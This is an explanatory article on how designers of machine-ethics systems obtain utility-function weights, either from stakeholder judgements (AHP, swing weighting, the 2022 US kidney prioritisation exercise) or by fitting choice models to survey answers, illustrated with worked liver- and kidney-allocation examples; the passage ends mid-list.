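# Deriving utility functions for machine ethics from stakeholder priorities or from empirical data

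## Utility functions in machine ethics and where their numbers come from

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. Many of its designs use a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number so that an agent (any program or machine that selects its own actions) can prefer the outcome with the higher number. Designers can get these numbers by asking stakeholders, the people affected by the agent's decisions or responsible for them, what ought to count and by how much. They can also estimate the numbers from empirical data, meaning records of what people and institutions have chosen and what happened afterwards. Both kinds of numbers exist for the US lung-allocation score, a formula for ranking patients waiting for a lung.

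Suppose a hospital program has one donor liver and two patients who match it. Patient A will probably die within weeks without a transplant and could expect to live about six years after one. Patient B can probably wait another year and could expect to live about sixteen years after a transplant. The program scores each patient from 0 to 1 on two attributes, or features of the outcome. A gets 0.9 for urgency and B gets 0.2. For years of life after the transplant, where twenty years scores 1, A gets 0.3 and B gets 0.8. Each patient scores higher on one attribute, so the program cannot choose between them until someone decides how much each attribute counts.

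| Weight on urgency | Weight on years of life | Total for A | Total for B | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.62 | B |

The order flips when the weight on urgency falls below about 0.42. The patients' medical records contain no such number.

### Weights, scores and probabilities

The totals in the table follow what decision analysts call the additive form:

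U(x) = w1·v1(x1) + w2·v2(x2) + ... + wn·vn(xn)

Here x1 to xn are the levels of the attributes (six years, sixteen years), each v converts a level into a score, and each w is a weight that sets how much an attribute counts relative to the others. A weight is meaningful only for a given scale range. If the hospital extended the years-of-life scale to forty years, both patients' scores on it would halve, and the weight on years would have to double relative to the weight on urgency to keep the decisions the same.

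The additive form also assumes that the credit for one attribute does not depend on the level of another. This is often reasonable but sometimes plainly false. If the program scored length of life and quality of life separately and added the scores, it would give full credit for ten extra years even if the patient would spend them in an irreversible coma.

So far the program has known what each choice would lead to. Usually it has only probabilities, and then the standard approach is to compare expected utilities:

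EU(action) = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the action × utility of the outcome)

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) describes a police robot that sees a gunman aiming at a victim. The gunman and the victim may each end up dead, wounded or unhurt, and Hibbard assigns the nine possible outcomes values from 0.0 (both dead) to 1.0 (both unhurt). If the robot shoots, the gunman dies and the victim is unhurt with probability 0.7. If it does not shoot, the gunman is unhurt and the victim dies with probability 0.7. Multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results gives 0.764 for shooting and 0.36 for not shooting, so the robot shoots.

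Hibbard's nine values fit the additive form exactly, with a weight of 0.8 on the victim's condition and 0.2 on the gunman's. If the two people are weighted equally and the probabilities stay the same, the totals are 0.55 if the robot shoots and 0.60 if it holds fire, so it lets the gunman shoot. Many readers will think this result is wrong. If it is, the error is in the weights rather than the forecast.

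### What the axioms settle

The usual justification for maximising expected utility is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put forward in 1944. It concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options.
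- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into two gambles, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if the agent can be described as maximising the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

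A ranking of outcomes is not enough to compare gambles by their average utility, because it doesn't record how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose one even gamble offers outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another offers outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the numbers record only an order, replacing the 5 with a 10 is equally valid and gives the second gamble the higher average. Preferences between gambles supply the missing distances. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and finds a certain trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a gamble with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is therefore three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

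The axioms do not determine which utility function is right. A liver program can satisfy all four whether it gives urgency a weight of 0.5 or 0.3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory as "a minimal account of rationality", one that leaves aside which desires are appropriate. The theorem also derives numbers from existing preferences, and a newly built program has none until somebody provides them. A designer can use the axioms to detect an incoherent set of answers, but not to decide whose answers to use.

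People's moral preferences may not meet the axioms. Completeness requires an answer to whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or to reach the age of sixty, and a thoughtful person might have none. Many people violate independence, without seeming irrational, in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. A utility function fitted to human choices is therefore likely to be an approximation. Hibbard accepted that some comparisons look impossible but argued that society makes them anyway, for instance when it divides money between education and health care, and that if people do not give powerful AI systems a complete set of preferences, some non-human process will fill in the rest. That is a good reason to supply an answer, but the answer will still be arbitrary where people have no view.

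### Factual inputs, evaluative inputs and four sources

The expected-utility formula takes two separate inputs, the probability of each outcome and its utility, or how much that outcome counts. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) separates them explicitly in its example of an imaginary hospital robot that serves up to three patients and has to recharge its battery. One function gives the probability of each outcome of answering a call or going to the charger, and another gives rewards for completed tasks and a penalty for a flat battery. The robot has no advance information about whether a call is for a glass of water or a resuscitation, so it uses a probability distribution over tasks. Data on past calls could help to estimate that distribution, but they cannot determine how much worse an unanswered call for resuscitation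 is than a flat battery.

The additive form combines factual and evaluative parts. The levels of the attributes are factual, because a follow-up study can show, for example, that a forecast of sixteen more years of life was too high. The weights are evaluative, and so is the list of attributes, since someone decided to include urgency and leave out, say, having young children. The scoring rules look technical but are also evaluative. A straight-line score for years of life treats the sixteenth year as worth as much as the first, which many people would disagree with.

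Designers can get the evaluative numbers in four ways, ranging from asking people directly to not asking them at all. The hospital could convene patients, surgeons and members of the public and ask them to state the weights. It could show the same people pairs of invented patients, record whom they would treat first, and estimate the weights that best fit their answers. It could instead fit weights to the decisions transplant committees made over the past ten years. Or it could use only measured outcomes, such as how long each recipient lived.

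Unlike the other sources, measured outcomes by themselves yield only forecasts. To derive weights from them, someone must choose a target, such as the greatest total number of years lived. An analyst can then calculate how much each patient characteristic adds to that total. Choosing the target is a value judgment, which is easy to overlook when every later step is statistical.

Researchers use terms loosely in this area, especially for surveys of hypothetical choices. Some call these surveys stakeholder input, because affected people answer the questions. Others call them empirical data, because researchers collect the answers and fit a model to them. Here, "stakeholder-defined priorities" are weights that people set or endorse when asked what ought to count. "Empirical data" are records of real decisions or their results that were not gathered by asking people to set the agent's weights.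 An answer about a hypothetical case is a "stated preference", while a "revealed preference" is one that an analyst infers from a choice somebody actually made. Weights fitted to stated preferences become stakeholder-defined priorities only if the people concerned see and endorse them.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

*Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) discussed top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches to machine ethics, and later surveys have kept these names. *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) explained that in a top-down design, an ethical theory such as utilitarianism, or a set of rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, controls how the whole system evaluates an action. In a bottom-up design, the system acquires its standards through learning, development or simulated evolution. A hybrid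 combines the two. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) describes a hybrid close to the liver case. Its theory is little more than a list of morally relevant features, and the rest comes from human judgements.

These categories do not correspond exactly to the four sources. A designer who adopts a theory still needs numbers. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) described a robot for which Vanderelst and Winfield had coded violations of Asimov's three laws as negative utilities, with the largest penalty for harm to a human. Nallur warned that a small change in the code, even a typing error that did not stop the program from running, could reverse the robot's priorities. The term "bottom-up" is also imprecise. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) uses it for machines that learn by observing how people act in real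 situations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applies it to Delphi, a model that learned from 1.7 million annotations of moral judgements. In *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) counted both inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from a record of behaviour, and training on human feedback as inference from human behaviour, although people usually give such feedback only when asked.

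Researchers disagree about whether people can write down what they value. Hibbard thought no set of rules could do this adequately, and concluded that machines should learn human values statistically. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* defends building machines from explicit principles on the grounds that such machines are easier to predict and their decisions are easier to scrutinise. The second reason is weaker for additive utility functions, because six weights on six named attributes are equally easy to read whether a committee chose them or a statistician estimated them. But the weights don't show why they have those values, and a committee can at least give reasons for the ones it chose.

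A more basic objection is that some duties should not be part of a sum at all. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, pointed out that if an injury scores −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are exactly as bad as one death, which few people believe. Changing the scores only changes how many injuries equal a death. Baum and colleagues made a similar argument with their hospital robot. The robot is beside a patient who needs resuscitation, and it has enough power to help but not to reach its charger afterwards. If further emergencies are likely, leaving to recharge can have a higher expected utility than staying. Baum and colleagues argued that the robot should stay, and that even someone who disagrees has reason not to build a robot that leaves, because people who saw it leave a dying patient would stop trusting it.

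The appeal to trust is weaker than it looks, since lost trust is itself a consequence and a designer could give it a weight. Baum and colleagues conceded that a fully capable moral agent would take it into account, but replied that present systems are not such agents and that people want guarantees in advance. Hibbard answered the objection differently, by scoring each whole history according to how many rules the agent broke and how serious they were. This works for rules that may give way to one another but not for a strictly absolute rule, because under the continuity axiom a small enough probability of breaking the rule is always worth some gain elsewhere. An agent that refuses every such trade can still make decisions, but no single von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function describes it.

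In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) distinguished hard constraints, which a program must never violate, from soft constraints, which it may stretch in pursuit of other goals. They matched hard constraints to what philosophers call absolute duties, and soft constraints to prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them. A soft constraint can enter a utility function as a weighted attribute. A hard constraint works better as a filter that removes options before the agent compares utilities. In the liver case, a rule against allocating organs by the patient's wealth could be such a filter. Patients A and B would both pass it, and the hospital would still need a weight for urgency.

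## Asking stakeholders for weights directly

The hospital can ask people how much weight to give urgency. An analyst lists the attributes, sets the range over which the program will score each one, and asks people to compare them. The analyst then computes weights from the answers, checks whether the answers are consistent, and shows people what decisions would follow. The best-known method for comparing attributes, computing weights and checking consistency is the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty introduced in the 1970s. It derives weights from judgements of how many times more important one attribute is than another. Alcorn's *Prioritizing Organ Transplant Allocation using AHP* explains that the US organ network has used AHP to collect views on allocating lungs, kidneys and pancreases.

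### A worked example

Suppose the hospital asks one surgeon about three attributes: urgency, benefit (years of life after the transplant) and distance (how far the liver must travel, with shorter trips scoring higher). She compares the attributes in pairs, of which there are three here and n(n − 1)/2 for n attributes. For each pair, she rates how much more important one attribute is than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). She judges urgency to be 2 times as important as benefit and 4 times as important as distance, and benefit to be 3 times as important as distance.

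| | Urgency | Benefit | Distance | Geometric mean of row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.000 | 0.558 |
| Benefit | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.145 | 0.320 |
| Distance | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.437 | 0.122 |

Each cell shows how many times more important the row's attribute is than the column's. The surgeon supplied only the 2, the 4 and the 3, and the analyst filled in the reciprocals. To get the weights, the analyst multiplies the three numbers in each row, takes the cube root of each product, and divides each root by the sum of all three, 3.582. For urgency, the product is 1 × 2 × 4 = 8, the cube root is 2, and the weight is 2/3.582 = 0.558.

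Saaty's own method uses the table's principal eigenvector, the set of weights that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table. The two methods always agree for three attributes but can differ for four or more if the answers are inconsistent.

The surgeon's answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency is twice as important as benefit, and benefit is 3 times as important as distance, then urgency should be 6 times as important as distance, but she said 4. The weights are a compromise, with urgency about 4.6 times as important as distance.

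The consistency ratio measures how large such disagreements are. The analyst multiplies each number in the urgency row by the weight of its column, adds the results, and divides by urgency's own weight. This gives 3.018 before rounding, where perfectly consistent answers would give exactly 3, the number of attributes. (With more attributes, the analyst uses the table's largest eigenvalue.) The rest of the calculation is:

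- Consistency index = (3.018 − 3) / (3 − 1) = 0.009
- Consistency ratio = 0.009 / 0.58 = 0.016, or about 0.02

The 0.58 is the average index for three-attribute tables filled in at random. Saaty proposed accepting ratios below 0.10, and analysts usually ask people to reconsider their answers if the ratio is higher. If the surgeon had rated urgency only twice as important as distance, her ratio would have been about 0.12.

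The cut-off is a convention, and passing it is weak evidence that the answers are good. A participant who calls every pair equal, perhaps to finish quickly, gets a perfect ratio of zero. Ishizaka and Siraj pointed out that a table with good overall consistency can still contain strong local inconsistencies.

The numbers assigned to verbal judgments can also affect the ranking. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, re-examined a NASA exercise for a planned lunar station. Astronauts had marked which of two features of the living quarters mattered more, without saying by how much, and NASA counted every such mark as a 2. For six of the features, the consistency ratio was 0.08, which passes the consistency check. When Mazurek and Calvo counted each mark as a 6 instead, the eigenvector method moved a room table above trash removal, although the astronauts'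 answers were unchanged. This example favours the geometric mean, which Mazurek and Calvo proved can never reverse an order in this way. It does not discredit the consistency cut-off, because the altered comparisons would fail the check badly.

The last step is to show the surgeon how her weights score patients. Patients A and B from the liver example score 0.9 and 0.2 on urgency and 0.3 and 0.8 on years of life. Suppose A is far from the donor and scores 0.1 on distance, while B is close and scores 0.9. The surgeon's weights give A an overall score of 0.61 and B 0.48. If she thinks B should have the liver, she can revisit her comparisons, or she may realise that the list lacks an attribute she cares about.

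### Rank reversal

Most of the argument about AHP is about using it to score the options as well as to weight the attributes. In Saaty's original version, the analyst rescales the options' scores on each attribute to add up to 1. In 1983 Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed that, with this rescaling, adding an option can reverse the order of the existing ones. *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aires and Ferreira, 2018) traces the debate to Belton and Gear's exchange with Saaty and his colleague Luis Vargas over the two years after 1983.

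The liver example shows the problem if we leave out distance, give urgency and years of life a weight of 0.5 each, and add a patient C. C scores a little lower than A on both attributes, so nobody would give C the liver while A is waiting.

| Patient | Urgency | Years of life | Total with A and B only | Total after C joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.545 | 0.352 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.455 | 0.360 |
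| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | | 0.287 |

A leads until C joins, and then B leads, although nobody has learned anything new about A or B. The rescaling causes this reversal. C is also urgent, so the urgency scores now add up to 1.9 instead of 1.1, and A's share of them falls sharply. The scores for years of life add up to 1.3, only a little more than before. The weights are still 0.5 and 0.5, but a given difference in urgency now affects the result less.

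Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, called AHP rankings arbitrary because the method assumes that people can set the weights without knowing which options they will apply to. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) proposed linking the weights to the rescaling. In the example, the weight on urgency would rise to 0.59 and the weight on years would fall to 0.41 when C is added. A then leads again, by 0.375 to 0.313.

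Saaty replied that a new option sometimes should change the order of the existing ones. In *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, he borrowed an example of a woman choosing between two hats. When the shop assistant finds a second copy of one hat, the woman may come to prefer the other because she does not want to meet someone wearing the same hat. In another of his examples, a company values Jack above Susan because only Jack has computer skills. After it hires John, who also has them, Susan becomes more valuable than Jack.

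These reversals are reasonable, but in both cases the new option changes a fact that matters. The first hat is no longer rare, and Jack's skills are no longer scarce. When Saaty adds a hat to his calculation, he also changes the judgements about rareness. A utility function with rareness as an attribute would also reverse its ranking. Patient C's arrival does not make A less urgent or improve B's prospects, so the hat example does not justify the reversal in the table.

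*Addressing Criticisms of the AHP* (Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker, 2009) recommended the "ideal mode" for cases where adding an option should not change the order of the others. The analyst divides each score by the best score on that attribute, and A leads B by 0.69 to 0.61 both before and after C is added. A new option that beat the best score on some attribute would still change the divisor, and could change the order. Saaty's "absolute measurement" avoids this by scoring each option against a fixed standard. For a program that ranks a changing list of patients, fixed scales are the better choice, and AHP can still supply the weights.

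### Why importance needs a range

Even with fixed scales, a weight depends on the range, because it measures how much the total rises when an attribute goes from the bottom of its scale to the top. The question "How important is distance?" therefore has no definite answer unless it specifies a range, and the surgeon's AHP questions did not mention ranges. When she called urgency 4 times as important as distance, she might have been thinking of livers that travel 50 miles or livers that travel 2,000.

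Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa put the question in a better form in 1976: if everything were at its worst level, which attributes would you rather improve to their best? Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards later developed this approach as swing weighting. In the liver case it would go as follows:

1. The analyst describes a patient at the bottom of every scale, who can safely wait a year, would gain no extra years of life, and is 500 miles from the donor.
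2. The surgeon chooses the one attribute she would most want to move to the top of its scale. She picks urgency, from "can wait a year" to "will die within weeks", and the analyst gives that swing 100 points.
3. She rates the other swings against it. Going from no extra years to twenty gets 60 points, and going from 500 miles to next door gets 20.
4. The analyst divides each number by the total of 180, which gives weights of 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11.

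These weights are close to the ones from AHP, but each now refers to a stated change. If the scale for years of life stopped at ten and each year counted equally, the swing in benefit would be worth 30 points. The weights would become 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13, even though the surgeon's values had not changed.

Experiments suggest that people do not adjust their weights well to an attribute's range on their own. Fischer (1995) found that when people rated importance directly, their weights did not change with the range at all. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, participants using either of two methods changed their weights by less than the theory requires.

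*Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) offered a more charitable explanation. Its two experiments suggested that people have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance, and are unwilling to change their weights because of a superficial change in the options. If so, importance ratings do carry information. But the analyst does not know which range each person imagined, and two people who give the same number may have imagined different ones. Swing weighting makes the range explicit, but the analyst still has to make sure people pay attention to it.

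### The 2022 US kidney exercise

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the US rules for allocating organs, used AHP while designing a new points score for kidney patients. The score was meant to replace a system that sorts patients into classes and ranks everyone in a higher class ahead of everyone in a lower one. Larkin (2022) reported in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* that 431 people took part online between January 27 and March 23. About 65 percent were professionals at transplant hospitals, 10 percent were patients or family members, and 1 percent were from the general public or another group.

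Participants compared eight patient profiles in 28 pairs, rating each pair on the scale from 1 to 9. The profiles included a medically urgent patient who could no longer get dialysis, a child, a past living donor, someone who had waited 10 to 15 years, and someone a short drive from the donor hospital. OPTN left out comparisons that it could settle with data. For example, it did not ask people to weigh blood type against sensitisation (antibodies that rule out many donors), because both affect a patient's chance of finding a match, and OPTN can measure that chance from clinical records.

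*Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (Larkin and White, 2022) reports that participants were told to assume that the two patients were identical except on the two attributes being compared, with each patient at the extreme of one of them, and to ignore how common each kind of patient is. This is close to a swing question. OPTN soon found that the range mattered, and four days after opening the exercise it changed the description of the nearby patient to make clear that the other patient was a very long flight away.

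However, OPTN asked for weights before it had settled all the ranges. Its workgroup chose the scale for waiting time on April 15, three weeks after the exercise closed. On that scale, a patient earns the full weight at ten years and keeps earning more with no ceiling, so someone who has waited fifteen years gets one and a half times the weight that the exercise was meant to inform.

Participants' overall preferences contained no cycles. They preferred the urgent patient to each of the other seven. The patient who was biologically hard to match came second, followed by the child and the past donor (between whom participants were split), the patient whose new kidney should last longest, the one who had waited longest, and the one who needed a kidney after an earlier liver transplant. Participants preferred every other patient to the nearby one.

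Accounts of how far the groups agreed seem to conflict. Larkin's report in April noted "variability" in the weights between groups, while the August update by Larkin and White found "general consistency". This is probably because the groups broadly agreed on the order of the attributes but differed in how much weight they gave each one, as OPTN (2022) reported in its minutes of April 15.

This difference can change who gets an organ. With the surgeon's weights of 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12, A got the liver. Weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 keep the three attributes in the same order, but A then scores 0.49 and B scores 0.59, so B gets the liver. Agreement on a ranking of priorities is therefore much weaker than agreement on a utility function.

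Participants' comments point to two other problems. Some objected to comparing a child with a patient whose kidney should last a long time. They expected a child's kidney to last a long time too, so they could not easily imagine the two patients as otherwise identical. Others said that distance should count for more when the kidney is of poor quality and would suffer from a long journey, which a single weight for distance cannot express. OPTN's design partly allows for this by multiplying some weights by a factor that depends on the donor.

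### From answers to policy

OPTN treated the results as a starting point. In its minutes of April 22, OPTN (2022) listed draft weights based on the combined answers of the community and the kidney committee:

- 15 percent each for medical urgency, children and past living donors
- 10 percent each for blood type, sensitisation and waiting time
- 5 percent each for tissue matching, expected longevity, kidney-after-liver patients and proximity

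These weights add up to 95 percent, so they were provisional. The workgroup then cut blood type to 5 percent, because a separate rule would already screen patients by blood type, and raised proximity to 10 percent to match the committee's own AHP results.

The change to proximity departs most clearly from what the wider group had said. Two weeks earlier, as OPTN (2022) recorded, a member had asked why the workgroup was considering 10 to 20 percent for proximity when the community's answers implied about 3 to 5 percent. Staff replied that the same had happened with lungs, where the committee changed the weight after looking at practical considerations. The resulting number is a committee's judgement, and calling it the community's weight would be misleading. There may still be good reasons for such a change, since moving organs further takes time and can damage them.

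OPTN did more than most to show people the consequences of their weights. It gave workgroup members a tool for changing the weights and seeing how a list of patients would reorder. According to OPTN's *Kidney Pancreas Continuous Distribution Meeting Summary* (2022), staff had also planned in January for the workgroup to repeat the exercise after discussing the results, because discussion can increase consensus. Both steps were for the workgroup, not all 431 participants. Others could respond through public comment, and OPTN's *Pancreas Committee Meeting Summary* (2022) noted concerns about the underrepresentation of some groups and the weight given to children and past donors.

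### Outcomes and incentives

Before the kidney exercise began, the economist Alvin Roth raised a more basic objection in *Deceased organ allocation in the U.S., moving towards a more continuous system* (2021). He described AHP as an orderly way of aggregating opinions, but one that cannot account for how the weights would affect transplant outcomes or how they might change incentives for diagnosis and treatment. A participant can say that urgent patients should come first without knowing how many more kidneys would fail as a result. And if a diagnosis earns a patient many points, doctors have a reason to make it more often.

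Some participants did think about incentives. Several wanted priority for past donors because it would encourage others to donate, and one opposed a weight for urgency because it was "very prone to gaming". Their answers still support Roth's point, because they combined how much participants valued helping a kind of patient with a guess about how people would behave. AHP cannot separate the two or correct a bad guess. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by asking people which results they want from the whole system instead of which patients they would put first.

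OPTN responded by simulating the weights before adopting them. Larkin and White (2023) reported the first results in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata*. Kidneys travelled further than under current policy in every version of the new score, including the one closest to the AHP answers. When the analysts raised the weight on proximity from 10 to 30 percent and reduced the others in proportion, waiting time counted for less, so transplant rates fell for Black patients and for people who had been on dialysis for more than five years. Few participants could have foreseen this effect while comparing two imaginary patients.

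Simulation therefore addresses much of Roth's concern about outcomes, if the committee is willing to change the weights in response, but little of his concern about incentives. Larkin and White acknowledged that the simulations rely on historical data and cannot predict changes in which organs hospitals accept. SRTR (2024), the registry that runs them, added that its latest kidney and pancreas simulation covered only donors whose organs hospitals had transplanted, so it could not show whether a set of weights would leave more kidneys unused. SRTR did not yet know whether it could model this credibly.

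## Estimating weights from choices between hypothetical cases

The hospital can fit weights to the surgeon's choices between invented patients instead of asking her how important urgency is. Each question then gives the level of every attribute, so she doesn't have to imagine a range. But her answers will rarely fit any set of weights exactly, and the answers of a few hundred people never will, so the analyst needs a model of how choices differ from those the utilities predict.

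### Utility plus noise

The usual model assumes that people choose whichever option has the higher total of utility plus noise. The utility, U, is the part that the analyst can calculate from the attributes. The noise is everything else, such as a passing mood, a misreading, or a consideration that the description left out. The textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) makes the same split, between a part that the researcher knows, apart from some numbers still to be estimated, and a part that the researcher treats as random. If the noise on each option is independent and follows a particular bell-like curve (the extreme value distribution), the chance that someone picks A over B is:

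P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B))))

People are equally likely to choose either of two options with equal utility. If one option's utility is higher by 1, they have a 73 percent chance of choosing it. The chance rises to 88 percent for a difference of 2 and 98 percent for a difference of 4.

Two well-known models are versions of this formula. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a positive score p and sets the chance that A beats B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)), which is the same thing if each score is exp(U). The multinomial logit model extends the formula to more than two options:

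P(A) = exp(U(A)) / (exp(U(A)) + exp(U(B)) + exp(U(C)) + ...)

The University of Chicago's *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) also derives this model from the psychologist Duncan Luce's axiom of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the axiom, the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. This is sometimes implausible. Suppose people choose patient A over patient B by 3 to 1, and then a third patient just like A is added. The model predicts odds of 3 to 3 to 1, so B's share falls from 25 percent to 14 percent. But the people who preferred B to A would probably still choose B, and A's supporters would split between the two similar patients.

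### Fitting the weights

Suppose the hospital asks 100 people to make two choices. The first is between A and B from the liver example. The second is between D, who scores 0.6 on urgency and 0.3 on years of life, and E, who scores 0.4 and 0.8.

| Question | First patient's lead on urgency | First patient's lead on years | Chose the first patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.7 | −0.5 | 75 of 100 |
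| D or E | 0.2 | −0.5 | 40 of 100 |

Turning the formula around, the difference in utility is the logarithm of the odds. For A and B the odds are 75 to 25, and the logarithm of 3 is 1.10. For D and E the odds are 40 to 60, which gives −0.41. With a as the coefficient on urgency and b as the coefficient on years, the analyst has two equations:

- 0.7a − 0.5b = 1.10
- 0.2a − 0.5b = −0.41

The solution is a ≈ 3 and b ≈ 2. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.60 on urgency and 0.40 on years.

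When there are more questions than coefficients, there is usually no exact solution. The analyst then looks for the coefficients that make the recorded answers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. In the example, the 200 answers are about 250 times less probable with coefficients of 2 and 2 than with coefficients of 3 and 2.

Coefficients of 30 and 20 would give the same weights, but the model would then predict that practically everyone chooses A. The ratio between coefficients reflects people's priorities, and their size reflects how predictable the choices are, because the model measures utility relative to the size of the noise. According to TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, the variance of the noise is π²/(6μ²), where μ is a scale that the analyst has to fix in advance, usually at 1.

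When an analyst pools many people's answers, disagreement between them also counts as noise. The same 75 to 25 split could mean that everyone leans slightly towards A, or that 75 people strongly prefer A and 25 strongly prefer B.

A model can also predict well with the wrong weights. The economist Daniel McFadden, who turned these ideas into a practical tool, described an early test in ACCESS Magazine. Before San Francisco's BART railway opened, his team forecast that it would carry 6.3 percent of trips to work, while the official forecast was about 15 percent. The true figure in 1975 was 6.2 percent. But McFadden admitted that his team was "right for the wrong reasons" to some extent, because it had overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how many would take the bus. An error in one coefficient had partly hidden an error in another. This may not matter much when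 forecasting passenger numbers, but a designer who copies the coefficients into an agent's utility function also copies their errors.

### Agreement is not importance

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* describes an early attempt to estimate such weights from surveys, run in 2016 and 2017, and use them in an allocation program. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and a program searches for the set of swaps that gives the most people a kidney. Often several sets tie, and the researchers wanted to break the ties in a way people would find fair.

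They first asked 100 people recruited online to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. Health affected by behaviour, such as drinking, had 53 mentions in favour and 5 against, and general health had 44 and 9. The next attribute, having dependants, had only 18 mentions in favour, so the researchers kept the first three. They acknowledged that they had used age as an example in the instructions, which probably raised its count.

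Next they turned each attribute into a choice of two levels, which makes eight possible patients, and asked 289 other people to compare all 28 pairs. They fitted a Bradley-Terry score to each patient from the 8,092 answers:

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | None | 0.103 |
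| 70 | Rare | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The first patient's score is more than four times the second's, which predicts that 81 percent of people would pick the first patient over the second. The scores don't measure how strongly anyone held that preference, and the researchers warned against concluding that saving the first patient is four times as important. If all 289 people had preferred the first patient only slightly, the gap between the scores would have been even larger. For this reason, and because nobody had compared saving one patient with saving two, the researchers used the scores only to choose between sets of swaps that helped the same number of people.

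They then simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. About 62 percent of patients found a match with or without the scores. Every kind of patient did about equally well without the scores, but when the scores were used, the top-scoring patients found a match nearly twice as often as the bottom-scoring ones. Almost all of the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types, since most other pairs found a match anyway.

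The researchers also replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993. This hardly changed who got a kidney, although the spacing can matter even in a tie-break. Under the original scores, a set of swaps that helps the first and last patients in the table totals 1.003, and one that helps the second and third totals 0.339. Under the evenly spaced scores, the totals are 1.993 and 1.997, so the second set would be chosen instead.

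The order of the profiles mattered far more than the exact scores, but a designer still needs to choose weights carefully. With only eight possible patients, one ranking settles every comparison between two people. Real patients can be any age and have many degrees of illness, and a program needs weights to rank them.

A single set of scores also hides disagreement among respondents. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, fitted a different model to the same answers. It assumes that each person has their own weights and estimates how those weights vary across the population. The model calculates the probability of one person's 28 answers by multiplying the probabilities of the individual answers under a given set of weights, then averaging over all the sets that the person might hold. Whenever a new patient and donor joined the simulated exchange,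 the program drew a set of weights at random and used it to rank the possible recipients of that donor's kidney.

Under this method the typical recipient ranked 3.24 out of 8, where 1 is best, compared with 3.66 under the single set of scores and 4.06 with no priorities. Freedman concluded that the new method satisfied people's preferences better. However, the ranks came from the same random draws that had guided the matching, which gave the method a built-in advantage on this measure. A stronger test would have compared the matches with answers from people whose data had not been used to fit the model.

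### What 63.8 percent accuracy means

Many such surveys are about automated vehicles. The best known is the Moral Machine, an online survey about unavoidable crashes. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) used one to try to produce a utility function that a vehicle could use. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, 78 percent of them students, and excluded two who failed attention checks. Each participant answered 24 questions. Each question described two actions the vehicle could take, and the participant could choose either one or neither.

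The descriptions covered six attributes with four levels each:

- physical harm
- psychological harm
- how far the victim was responsible for the danger
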